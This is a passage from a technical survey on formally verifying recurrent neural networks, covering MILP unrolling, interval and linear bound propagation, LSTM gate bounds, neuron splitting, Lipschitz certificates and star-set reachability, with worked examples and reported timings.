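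Because solvers round their numbers, Lomuscio and Maganti let each neuron's output deviate slightly from its exact value and capped the sum of these deviations, usually at $10^{-6}$. This tolerance can only add solutions, so it does not undermine a verdict of "unreachable", but one should check any reported solution by running the network. Recurrence can amplify the deviations. For example, in a neuron that stays active and has a recurrent weight of 2, an error of $10^{-6}$ grows to about 1 in twenty steps.

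Lomuscio and Maganti left recurrent networks to future work.

### RNSVerify

Lomuscio took up that work with Akintunde, Kevorchian and Pirovano, and in 2019 they presented a tool called RNSVerify. They wrote that they knew of no other method for formally verifying systems based on recurrent networks.

RNSVerify analyses the loop of network and environment from the first section. If $s_n$ is the environment's state after $n$ steps and $o(s_n)$ is the network's observation of it, the next state is

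$$s_{n+1} = \tau\big(s_n,\ f(o(s_0), \dots, o(s_n))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network's output after it has processed the sequence, and $\tau$ is the environment's rule for the next state. Both $o$ and $\tau$ must be piecewise linear, or the user must replace them with piecewise linear approximations.

A standard feed-forward network takes all its inputs at the first layer, whereas an RNN uses each input only at its own time step. The unrolled network therefore has to carry later inputs through the earlier layers without letting the ReLUs set their negative values to zero. Akintunde and colleagues define two constructions for this. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the input weights $U$ in the first layer and carries the products, so each waiting input takes up as many entries as there are hidden units. "Input on demand" carries the raw inputs and multiplies each by $U$ at its time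 step. Both constructions give exactly the same output as the RNN, but input on demand is more compact when each input has fewer entries than the hidden state, as in their experiment.

To check that a condition holds after $k$ steps, RNSVerify collects the inequalities that describe the starting states and, for each step, the observation, the unrolled network and the environment's move. It adds the negation of the condition and passes everything to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. Any solution is a run of $k$ steps that violates the condition. If there is no solution, the condition holds after $k$ steps from every allowed start.

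Akintunde and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum that an RNN with 16 hidden units is supposed to keep upright by pushing left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts upright or up to π/64 to the right, and may already be moving further right. They checked whether it always leans less than $\epsilon$ to the left after $n$ steps. For three steps and $\epsilon = \pi/70$, the solver found a violation. When the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network keeps pushing the same way, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left, beyond the limit of 0.045.

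They ran every combination of one to eight steps and four values of $\epsilon$ on a machine with 4 GB of memory. For $\epsilon = \pi/10$, Gurobi took these times:

| Steps | Input on start (seconds) | Input on demand (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 20.57 | 10.04 |
| 6 | 73.97 | 13.99 |
| 7 | 54.30 | 31.93 |
| 8 | 693.2 | 0.689 |

At eight steps, the two constructions produce equivalent networks with the same property to check, yet verification took a thousand times as long with input on start. The drop in the right-hand column from 32 seconds to less than one probably means the property fails at eight steps. A solver can stop at the first violation, but to prove a property it has to rule out every run.

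Input on start was slightly faster than input on demand in five of the 32 cases, all at two or three steps, although Akintunde and colleagues say that input on demand did better in every case. They also say that the tool, RNSVerify, scales well with the number of steps, but eight steps of a 16-unit network is weak evidence for that. When Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, ran RNSVerify on a network with two layers of 32 units, it timed out from six steps on.

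### How the problem grows

An RNN with 100 ReLU units, unrolled over 50 steps, has 5,000 hidden neurons and so needs up to 5,000 binary variables. ReLUs in the output layers add more, and so does approximating the environment with a ReLU network, as Akintunde and colleagues did for the pendulum. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* counts $(t-1)\cdot n$ new nodes for $n$ memory units and $t$ steps. It concluded in 2020 that unrolling could handle only small networks over a few steps.

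RNSVerify needs far more than this. The network acts at every step, and for each action the procedure adds a fresh unrolling that starts again from the first observation. The hidden state after step 1 therefore appears once in the unrolling for the first action, again in the one for the second, and so on. Over $k$ steps that makes $k(k+1)/2$ copies of the hidden layer instead of $k$:

| Steps | Hidden ReLUs, one copy per step | Hidden ReLUs, fresh unrolling per action |
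|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 127,500 |

The carried inputs add further variables. Akintunde and colleagues list the total number of variables for their 16-unit network at one to eight steps, and the totals for each construction fit a cubic curve exactly. At eight steps, there are 4,970 variables with input on demand and 11,130 with input on start. Extending the curves to 50 steps gives about 342,000 and 1.5 million variables, respectively.

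Most of this can be avoided by defining the hidden state at each step directly from the one before, as Hosseini and Lomuscio do. No later action then requires a second copy of it, and each input can enter at its own step. Hosseini and colleagues show that the number of variables in such a recursive encoding grows only linearly with the horizon.

They also reduce the number of binary variables by computing rough lower and upper bounds on the sum entering each ReLU before calling the solver. If the sum cannot be negative, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, and if it cannot be positive, the ReLU outputs 0. Only unstable neurons, whose sum may have either sign, still need a binary variable, so 5,000 is an upper limit. This step tends to eliminate fewer variables at later time steps, because the bounds loosen.

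Even with both improvements, the solving time rises much faster than the number of variables. On Hosseini and colleagues' network with two layers of 32 units, checking a property took 50 to 56 seconds at five steps and 396 to 553 seconds at ten.

### What a fixed horizon leaves out

For the horizon it covers, unrolling gives an exact answer, apart from rounding, and any refutation comes with a run that an engineer can replay. Most other methods give up these advantages. In a control problem, the answer is exact only for the model given to the solver. The pendulum's real motion involves a sine, which Akintunde and colleagues replaced with linear pieces, so a run that violates the property in the model should also be replayed in the original simulation. A proof carries over only if the approximation error is negligible or the inequalities allow for it.

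Unrolling cannot prove a claim for sequences of every length, because each query contains a fixed number of copies of the network. An engineer who has proved a property for ten steps needs a new query to prove it for eleven, and reusing anything from the old query is harder than one might expect.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues point out in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) that verifiers usually start each query from scratch, even when it closely resembles the last. Their method records conflicts, combinations of active and inactive neurons that the solver has shown to be impossible, and reuses them in later queries. In one experiment with 491 queries from a spacecraft docking problem, this cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. Their proof that reuse is sound requires the later query to concern the same network, with input and target sets no larger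 than before. A longer horizon does not meet these conditions, because it adds a layer and moves the target to a different step.

A conflict recorded for one number of steps may not hold for another, as the one-neuron network shows. Suppose the target is a state of at least 1.2 after two steps. If the neuron is inactive at step 1, its state there is 0, so the state at step 2 is at most 1. The solver therefore records the conflict "not inactive at step 1". But if the target is set after three steps instead, the neuron can be inactive at step 1 and still reach it, since inputs of 1 at steps 2 and 3 bring the state to 1.5. A verifier that kept the conflict would discard runs that reach the target, and could prove a false claim.

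Conflicts that follow from the first ten steps alone, whatever the target, do remain valid. A verifier could keep them if it tracked which inequalities each conflict depends on. Elsaleh and colleagues do not address this case, and their experiments are on feed-forward networks.

### Why repeated weights do not help by themselves

The layers of an unrolled network all use the same weights. With 100 hidden units and 50 steps, the recurrent part has 10,000 distinct weights, compared with 490,000 in an ordinary feed-forward network of the same shape. It seems a solver should be able to analyze the layer once and apply the result 50 times.

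But the solver searches over the binary variables that record whether each neuron is active at each step, and these do not repeat across steps. In the one-neuron network, an input of 1 always makes the neuron active and an input of −1 always makes it inactive, because the state stays below 2. Each of the $2^k$ patterns over $k$ steps therefore occurs for some input sequence, even though the network has a single recurrent weight. Having few different numbers in the inequalities does not help either. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* shows that the feed-forward problem remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is 0, one fixed positive value, or one fixed negative value.

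In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether a ReLU network at most four neurons wide, repeatedly taking its own output as its next input, reaches a target within $T$ rounds. The problem is NP-complete when measured against $T$, NEXPTIME-complete when measured against the number of digits of $T$, and undecidable when the number of rounds is unlimited.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm's proof simulates a Turing machine with Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 encoding, in which only the digits 1 and 3 are valid. But a verifier's starting set is typically a box, and almost every point in a box has invalid digits. The network could reach the target from such a point without simulating any real computation. To prevent this, the proof uses the fourth coordinate as a flag that becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to 0, and it requires the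 flag to be 0 in the target. Since the machine can be universal, a single block with fixed weights can run every program, so the difficulty can come entirely from the starting set and the number of rounds.

This is strong evidence that shared weights alone do not make the worst case easier, but we can infer less from it about trained RNNs. The repeated block may contain many layers, receives no new input after the start, and multiplies a coordinate by four with each move along the tape. Bournez and colleagues say their analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They also believe the two harder results fail for networks that never increase distances.

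Zhang and Xu compute exact reachable sets for closed-loop ReLU networks without unrolling them into copies, but to make the method scale they have to relax some of the unstable neurons, which makes the sets inexact. Because a recurrent network repeats the same update at every step, a proof about one step can apply to all of them. For example, the proof that the one-neuron state never reaches 2 examines a single update but holds for sequences of any length.

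## How far do numerical bounds carried through time get?

Unrolling an RNN gives exact answers for short horizons but soon takes too long as the horizon grows. A faster approach is to compute bounds on each neuron's value at each step. These bounds over-approximate the reachable set, and the computation grows only moderately with the horizon. However, any slack in the bounds at one step carries into the calculation for the next.

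### Intervals

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. To get the limits for the next step, the verifier takes the worst case of each term in the weighted sum separately. It then applies the activation function to both ends, which is valid because ReLU and tanh never decrease. Suppose neuron $j$ can differ from the middle of its interval by $r_j$, and input $k$ by $e_k$. The sum entering neuron $i$ can then differ from its own middle value by

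$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j + \sum_k |U_{ik}|\, e_k.$$

This costs about as much as running the network twice. For the one-neuron network from the first section, it gives the exact reachable set at every step. With two neurons, it can go badly wrong. Consider the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + b)$, which has no inputs, with

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 - 2\sqrt 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

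The state $(2, 2)$ maps to itself, and $W$ rotates any deviation from it by 45 degrees each step. If the starting states fill a square of half-width 0.001 around $(2, 2)$, both neurons stay active and the square only rotates. At step 20 it has made two and a half turns and covers the same states as at the start.

The interval calculation multiplies the half-width by $\sqrt 2$ at every step, because each row of $W$ has two entries of size $1/\sqrt 2$. After 20 steps the computed box has a half-width of 1.024 and is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as wide as the true set. At step 22 the lower limit for the sums falls below zero, so the verifier has to treat both neurons as unstable, although neither ever switches off.

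The error comes from the shape of the box. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it includes four triangles that the network never reaches. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses it in an even larger one. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

Intervals can grow faster in networks with more neurons. A network of 64 neurons can have recurrent weights of ±1/8 arranged so that distances never change, yet its intervals grow eightfold per step, or about two million times in seven steps. Intervals can also grow in a contracting network. If we multiply $W$ above by 0.9 and adjust the bias to keep $(2,2)$ fixed, the true deviations shrink to 12 per cent of their original size in 20 steps, while the intervals grow 124-fold. In a tanh network the limits can't go beyond −1 and 1, but an interval that fills this whole range gives no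 information about the neuron's value.

### Lines in place of numbers

Linear bounds avoid the wrapping effect by keeping track of how neurons depend on each other. For each neuron, the verifier finds two straight lines that enclose the activation function on the interval $[l, u]$ of possible sums $z$. With ReLU, only unstable neurons need an approximation. For these, Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use two parallel lines:

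$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper line is $z/2 + 1/2$ and the lower line is $z/2$. The vertical gap between them is $-lu/(u-l)$, which is at most a quarter of the interval's width.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, applied such lines to RNNs, in what they believed to be the first method with guaranteed robustness bounds for these networks. To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier starts from the output equation and works backward. If a neuron at the last step has a positive coefficient, the verifier replaces the neuron by its upper line, and if the coefficient is negative, by its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the sums at that step. Those sums are linear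 in the last input and the previous hidden state, so the verifier can repeat the replacement one step earlier, and so on back to the known starting state. What remains is

$$y \le k + \sum_{t=1}^{m} a_t \cdot x_t,$$

where $k$ is a constant and the $a_t$ are vectors of coefficients. If an attacker may shift each entry of the original input $x_t^0$ by at most $\epsilon$, the right-hand side is largest at

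$$k + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left( a_t \cdot x_t^0 + \epsilon \,\|a_t\|_1 \right),$$

where $\|a_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Exchanging the roles of the two lines gives a lower bound. The lines for each step depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier has to bound the sums at step 1 first, then those at step 2, and so on. If it works back to the start each time, the work grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

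In the rotating network every neuron is active, so backward substitution is exact. It multiplies the matrices together to get $W^{20}$, which just reverses the sign of each deviation, and returns the correct half-width of 0.001. It takes absolute values only once, at the end, whereas the interval method takes them at every step. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes store tilted shapes directly, so they would also follow the rotation exactly.

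Unstable neurons can still make linear bounds useless. Suppose a network stores a signed number in two ReLU neurons, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. The first input $x$, between −1 and 1, gives $p_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and after that

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} - n_{t-1}), \qquad n_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_{t-1} - p_{t-1}).$$

The output $p_t - n_t$ equals $x$ at every step. But with the parallel lines, $p_1 \le x/2 + 1/2$ and $n_1 \ge -x/2$, so the best upper bound the verifier can get is $p_1 - n_1 \le x + 1/2 \le 1.5$. This wider range moves the lines for the next step further apart, and the bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After 20 steps the bound is about 3,325, while the true maximum is still 1.

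Plain intervals do better here. They show that both neurons stay between 0 and 1, so the output stays between −1 and 1. Changing the lower line also works. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU, and with slope 0 the bound on $p_1 - n_1$ becomes $x/2 + 1/2$, which is at most 1 and stays so at later steps. A verifier can therefore do much better by computing both kinds of bound and keeping the tighter one, or by choosing its lines to suit the claim.

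Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the verifier compares two labels. Ko and colleagues bound each score separately and require the lower bound for the correct label to exceed the upper bound for every other label. Suppose the correct label's score is $x + 0.2$ and another label's is $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The correct label's score is always larger, but the proof fails because its lower bound is −0.8 and the other score's upper bound is 1. If the verifier subtracts the scores before bounding them, $x$ cancels, the difference is 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

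### How tight the first bounds were

Ko and colleagues trained RNNs and LSTMs to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with each image cut into strips that the network reads in sequence. For each image they searched for the largest $\epsilon$ that their bounds could certify. They also ran an attack to find a small perturbation that changes the answer. The true threshold lies between the two. These are the averages for networks with 32 hidden units, when the attacker may change every pixel:

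| Steps | RNN, certified | RNN, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

For the plain RNN, the smallest perturbation the attack finds is 13 times the certified radius at four steps and 35 times at fourteen. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might find smaller perturbations. But as the sequence gets longer, the certified radius falls by more than half, while the perturbation the attack needs doesn't shrink. This suggests that the bounds are getting looser rather than the networks more fragile.

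The calculation was also slow. Certifying 1,000 images on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with fourteen.

### Gates need planes

An LSTM cell updates its two vectors by

$$c_t = \sigma_s(f_t)\, c_{t-1} + \sigma_s(i_t) \tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma_s(o_t) \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the sigmoid, the products are entry by entry, and $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ are weighted sums of the input and the previous hidden state. Each hidden unit thus involves three products per step. A GRU has products of the same kind. Since a product depends on two variables, the verifier has to enclose it between two planes of the form $Av + Bz + C$.

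Formulas give the best linear bounds for a sigmoid or tanh on its own. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that no such formula exists when these functions appear in a product, whose surface is neither convex nor concave.

Even the best planes leave a large gap. Suppose a forget gate computes $\sigma_s(v)\,c$, with $v$ between −2 and 2 and $c$ between −1 and 1. The product is −0.88 at the corner $v = 2$, $c = -1$ and 0.12 at the opposite corner. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so a plane that lies below the surface is at most −0.38 at the centre, where the true value is 0. By the same argument, a plane above the surface is at least 0.38 there. Splitting the range of $v$ at 0 halves this minimum gap to 0.19 at the centre of each half.

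Ko and colleagues look for each plane by gradient descent, which is the reason their LSTM calculations take so long. Ryou and colleagues object that the search is expensive and comes with no guarantee that it finds the best plane. Their own verifier, PROVER, does the following for a lower plane:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible values and finds, by linear programming, the plane that lies below the surface at all these points with the smallest total gap. This is a small problem with three unknowns.
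2. It computes exactly how far the plane rises above the surface anywhere between the points, and lowers it by that amount. The worst point can only be a corner, a point on an edge where the slope of the difference is zero, or an interior point where both slopes are zero. Each case reduces to a polynomial equation of degree four or less.

The second step makes the bound sound, and more sample points in the first bring the plane closer to the best one.

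The tightest plane for one product may not be the best for proving the final claim, just as the parallel lines were a poor choice for the network that stores a signed number. So Ryou and colleagues compute five candidate planes for each bound. One comes from samples over the whole rectangle, and each of the others comes from samples in one of the four triangles formed by its diagonals. Any weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so PROVER can adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the difference between the correct score and a rival one. It stops as soon as that bound is positive.

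*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) also certifies RNNs, with text as a main application, and uses the result to identify the most sensitive word in a sentence. Ko and colleagues had tried something similar on a question classifier, where "name" was among the three words with the smallest certified radius in a question about an entity, and "mountain" was among the three in a question about a location. These radii are distances between word vectors, so they don't directly show which substitutions are safe.

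### Results on images and speech

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads a digit in seven strips. They used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. PROVER certified larger perturbations at every strip. When only the first strip was perturbed, PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with adjusted ones, while POPQORN took 2,160.

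The next tests used 100 images per network and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01. With 32 hidden units, PROVER certified 91 per cent of the images at four steps and 63 per cent at seven, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Adjusting the planes helped most in deeper networks. With three LSTM layers and four steps, single planes certified 65 per cent of the images and adjusted planes certified 95 per cent.

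Both groups also measured the largest change they could certify in a single element of the sequence, and found that it was smaller for early elements than for late ones. Ko and colleagues, who used digits recorded as pen strokes, attribute this to the data, because an early movement shifts everything drawn after it and so affects the shape more. Ryou and colleagues attribute it to the method, because an approximation error at the first step passes through all the later ones. Certified radii alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Attacking each element in turn would help, since the perturbations an attack finds contain no approximation error.

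PROVER was the first verifier applied to speech classifiers. A pipeline of Fourier transforms, squares and logarithms turns each recording into a sequence of frames before it reaches the network, and the verifier has to bound these operations too. Ryou and colleagues tested the verifier on spoken digits, with about 15 frames per recording and perturbations 80 decibels below the recording's peak. When they replaced the linear bounds for squares and logarithms with intervals, the share of recordings certified fell from 70 to 20 per cent. The LSTM kept its bounding planes, so this drop measures the value of linear bounds in the preprocessing only.

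On a harder task with 35 spoken words, PROVER certified 75 per cent of recordings at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100. Even at −100 decibels, each sample may change by only a hundred-thousandth of the peak, which is at most a third of the smallest step in 16-bit audio. The method can handle a whole speech pipeline with two LSTM layers of 50 units, but only for noise far quieter than a listener might notice. Ryou and colleagues also ran PROVER on a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, so network size was less of an obstacle than the number of steps and the size of the perturbation.

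### Splitting neurons

The gap at an unstable neuron disappears if the verifier handles the neuron's positive and negative sums separately. Lin and Hong start with POPQORN's bounds. If these fail to certify a sequence, they choose one unstable neuron at one step and split the problem into two cases, one where its sum is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The verifier recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each case, and certifies the sequence only if it can prove both cases. Otherwise, it splits another neuron.

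Splitting tightens the lines for tanh and sigmoid but does not make them exact, and 0 is not always the best place to split. In their LSTM experiments, Lin and Hong choose the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines.

Twenty successive splits can produce a million cases, so the verifier can split only some of the unstable neurons. Lin and Hong rank these neurons with SHAP, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They keep the five neurons with the largest contributions and split them in order of time, because a tighter bound at an early step improves all the later ones. They allow at most 31 splits, the number in a full tree of depth five. A poor ranking wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

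They tested this on plain RNNs that read CIFAR10 images (small photographs in ten classes) row by row or in larger pieces, on RNNs that read pen strokes, and on LSTMs that read MNIST digits. Each setting used the first 50 samples. For every sample they raised $\epsilon$ in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, and then tried splitting at that value. If splitting gave a proof, they counted the sample as recovered. Adding up their results over network sizes gives these totals, with ReLU and tanh combined for the plain RNNs:

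| Networks | Steps | Original bounds failed | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 16 to 64 units | 8 | 290 | 182 (63%) |
| | 12 | 297 | 138 (46%) |
| | 24 | 300 | 92 (31%) |
| | 32 | 300 | 77 (26%) |
| Pen strokes, 16 to 128 units | 30 | 400 | 119 (30%) |
| | 35 | 400 | 78 (20%) |
| | 40 | 400 | 66 (17%) |
| | 45 | 400 | 57 (14%) |
| LSTM on MNIST, 4 to 32 units | 1 | 127 | 70 (55%) |
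| | 2 | 176 | 112 (64%) |
| | 4 | 200 | 89 (45%) |
| | 7 | 200 | 42 (21%) |

Lin and Hong explain that recovery falls as sequences get longer because the number of splits is fixed and each split removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. A 64-unit network has 2,880 neurons to consider over 45 steps, and the method splits at most five per case. For LSTMs, recovery starts to fall after only two steps. At seven steps, splitting recovered 8 of 50 samples for the 32-unit LSTM, the largest they tried.

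The table shows how often splitting helps, but not by how much. A recovered sample may have gained 0.001 or less in certified radius. Each setting also has only fifty samples, and Lin and Hong note that repeating the experiment over several trained networks would show how much the results vary. On pen strokes, splitting recovered none of the tanh samples with 128 units and 35 or 40 steps.

Splitting also adds time in every configuration, and more for tanh than for ReLU, because the verifier has to compute new lines in each case. Lin and Hong cite a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues that splits general nonlinear functions and is not specific to RNNs. They don't run it, so their results don't show whether a general-purpose tool would have certified the same LSTMs.

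### One bound for every input

The methods described so far certify one input sequence at a time. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes a single Lipschitz constant $L$ for all sequences of a given length, which guarantees that changing the input by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $Ld$. The input includes the initial hidden state, because controllers often restart a network from a state that is only approximately correct.

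They unroll the network and use one fact about tanh. If the sum entering a neuron changes by $\Delta v$, the neuron's value changes by some $\Delta h$ of the same sign and no greater size, so $\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h)$ is never negative. The method looks for the smallest number $\rho$, together with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, such that

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta \text{input}\|^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta h_i (\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i) \le 0$$

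for every combination of changes, including combinations that the network can't produce. The sum on the left is never negative in a real run, so the first two terms together can't be positive, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Solvers for semidefinite programs, a class of convex optimisation problems, can find the best $\rho$ and $\lambda_i$.

ReLU satisfies the same inequality. For the rotating network, the method gives $L = 1$ at every horizon. This is exact because the method measures straight-line distance, which rotation doesn't change.

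Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh RNNs to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For sequences of 1 to 100 steps, they compared their upper bound on the ratio of output change to input change with the largest ratio a gradient search could find. The true maximum lies between the two. The bound was less than 1 per cent above the search result for one step, and the gap levelled off at about 30 per cent for long sequences. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower ratios than the gradient search, and the shortfall grew with sequence length.

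The networks were easier than those POPQORN was tested on, so a gap of 30 per cent at 100 steps is less of an improvement on POPQORN's results at fourteen steps than it looks. Training continued until the norm of $W$ was below 1, which made all the networks contracting, so an error made at one step shrinks at the next. Hamelbeck and Schiffer don't state how many hidden units the networks had, so the experiment gives little evidence about larger ones.

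They also tried to tighten the result for inputs known to lie between −1 and 1 by carrying interval bounds through time and using them to limit the slope of tanh at each neuron. The constant fell by only 1.1 per cent on average, which they considered too little to justify giving up a bound that holds for every input.

The constant guarantees only a weaker limit on the output error when noise affects every step, because the distance $d$ covers the whole sequence. If each of the three inflows is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, $d$ is $0.01 \times \sqrt{300}$, or about 0.17. The limit is then about 17 times what it would be for a single reading that is off by 0.01. A bound on the last output also does not cover the earlier ones, so bounding every output in a sequence of 100 steps means solving 100 optimisation problems, one for each length.

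## Can the reachable set itself be computed step by step?

The recursion for reachable sets, $H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}((W H_{t-1} + b) \oplus U X_t)$, combines affine maps, a Minkowski sum and ReLU. A verifier can compute each step exactly if it stores sets in a form that can represent the result of each operation. Boxes can't, because a rotated box is generally not axis-aligned. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes can for ReLU networks, but each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces in the reachable set.

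### Star sets

A star set contains every point that a certain formula can produce:

$$\Theta = \{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\ \ l \le \alpha \le u \,\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre and the $v_i$ are the basis vectors. The numbers $\alpha_i$, called predicate variables, can take any values that satisfy the linear constraints. Every bounded convex polyhedron can be described this way.

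For example, the small square around $(2, 2)$ in the previous section's rotating network has its centre at $(2, 2)$, basis vectors $(0.001, 0)$ and $(0, 0.001)$, and two predicate variables between −1 and 1. At each step, the verifier applies the affine map to the centre, multiplies the basis vectors by $W$, and leaves the limits on the predicate variables unchanged, so it still has the exact square after 20 steps.

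The recurrence needs three operations on stars, and each takes only a few matrix products. Here $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors:

| Operation | Centre | Basis vectors | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ | $Wc + b$ | $WV$ | unchanged |
| Intersection with the half-space $Hx \le g$ | $c$ | $V$ | add $(HV)\alpha \le g - Hc$ |
| Minkowski sum with a second star | $c + c'$ | columns of $V$ and $V'$ | those of both stars |

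A verifier could instead describe a polyhedron by inequalities on $x$ itself, but affine maps are then hard to compute, especially when they flatten the set, as happens when ReLU sets a neuron to zero. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool that Tran and colleagues later extended to RNNs, reports that the exact algorithm for feed-forward networks runs much faster with star sets than with polyhedra.

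Predicate variables also record which quantities depend on each other. If two neurons both depend on $\alpha_3$, the star keeps that link, so their $\alpha_3$ terms can cancel in a later step. The verifier finds the exact range of one neuron by solving two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. It can get a looser range more quickly by ignoring every constraint except the limits $l$ and $u$.

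### One step of the recurrence

Tran and colleagues process a sequence as follows. At each step they take every star in the current list of hidden states, apply the recurrent weights and bias, and add the star of new inputs by a Minkowski sum. They then go through the neurons one at a time:

- If the sum entering the neuron cannot be negative, the star stays as it is.
- If the sum cannot be positive, that coordinate becomes zero.
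- If the sum can have either sign, the star splits in two. One half gets the constraint that the sum is at least 0 and keeps its values. The other gets the constraint that the sum is negative, and its coordinate becomes zero.

The one-neuron network from the first section, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, shows how the list grows. The first input, $\alpha_1$, is between −1 and 1. It can have either sign, so the verifier gets one star with $h_1 = \alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, and another with $h_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_1 < 0$.

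At the second step, a new variable $\alpha_2$ enters. The first star becomes $0.5\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, which ranges from −1 to 1.5, and splits. The second becomes $\alpha_2$ and also splits. The four resulting stars cover the intervals from 0 to 1.5 and from 0 to 1, and the point 0 twice. Their union is $H_2 = [0, 1.5]$, the same set as before.

The Minkowski sum is correct here because the new input does not depend on the old state. If it did, the two would have to share predicate variables.

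This method never builds the unrolled network, and Tran and colleagues present this as the main difference from RNSVerify. However, each star still encodes one branch of the unrolled problem. In their experiments, an input has 40 entries, so a star has 40 predicate variables after one step and 800 after twenty. The number of constraints also grows in proportion to the horizon.

The verifier can use the record of past inputs to find counterexamples. When an output star overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the star's constraints. Substituting the remaining values of $\alpha$ into the input stars gives every input sequence in that branch that leads to a violation. The exact method can therefore return every counterexample, whereas a MILP solver normally stops at one.

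### How the number of sets grows

With $n$ hidden units, each star can split into $2^n$ at every step. The $p$ outputs can split the final stars again, so Tran and colleagues give a worst case of

$$2^{Tn + p}$$

stars after $T$ steps.

The one-neuron network reaches this limit in its hidden states. Every star contains a state close to 0, and an input between −1 and 1 can push the sum to either side of 0. The list therefore doubles at every step and has 1,048,576 stars after twenty. Half of them are the single point 0, and all of them together cover one interval. The verifier could merge the copies if only the reachable set were needed, but it would lose the record of which inputs led to which copy.

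Other networks produce far fewer stars than the limit. The network from the previous section that stores a signed number in two neurons receives its only input at the first step. Splitting that input into positive and negative values fixes the sign of every later sum, so there are two stars at every horizon. The worst case for two neurons and twenty steps is $2^{40}$ stars, about a trillion, before counting outputs.

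Tran and colleagues measured the growth on a small speaker-recognition RNN with one hidden layer. They took 25 fixed inputs, repeated each at every time step, and allowed every entry to change by up to 0.01. The last column gives the theoretical limit for a network with just two hidden units and one output, as a yardstick for the counts of their most expensive input:

| Steps | Output sets | Time (seconds) | Limit for $n = 2$, $p = 1$ |
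|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 | 2.1 million |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 | 2.1 billion |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 | 2.2 trillion |

All four counts are Fibonacci numbers, five places apart in the sequence. Such numbers arise when, for example, a neuron can switch off at any step but not at two steps in a row. That would explain why the count grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step, though the counts alone can't confirm it. If the sequence continued, there would be 514,229 sets at thirty steps. Computing them at 0.09 seconds each, as in the twenty-step run, would take about 13 hours, and the time per set was rising.

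Most inputs were far easier. At twenty steps, ten of the 25 had a single output set, while five accounted for 99 per cent of the total time. When no neuron crosses zero anywhere in the input set, the network is an affine map over that set, and the exact method takes a few hundredths of a second. This happened often because the perturbation was only 0.01. Larger perturbations would make more neurons cross zero, so these times are a poor guide to how long wider input sets would take.

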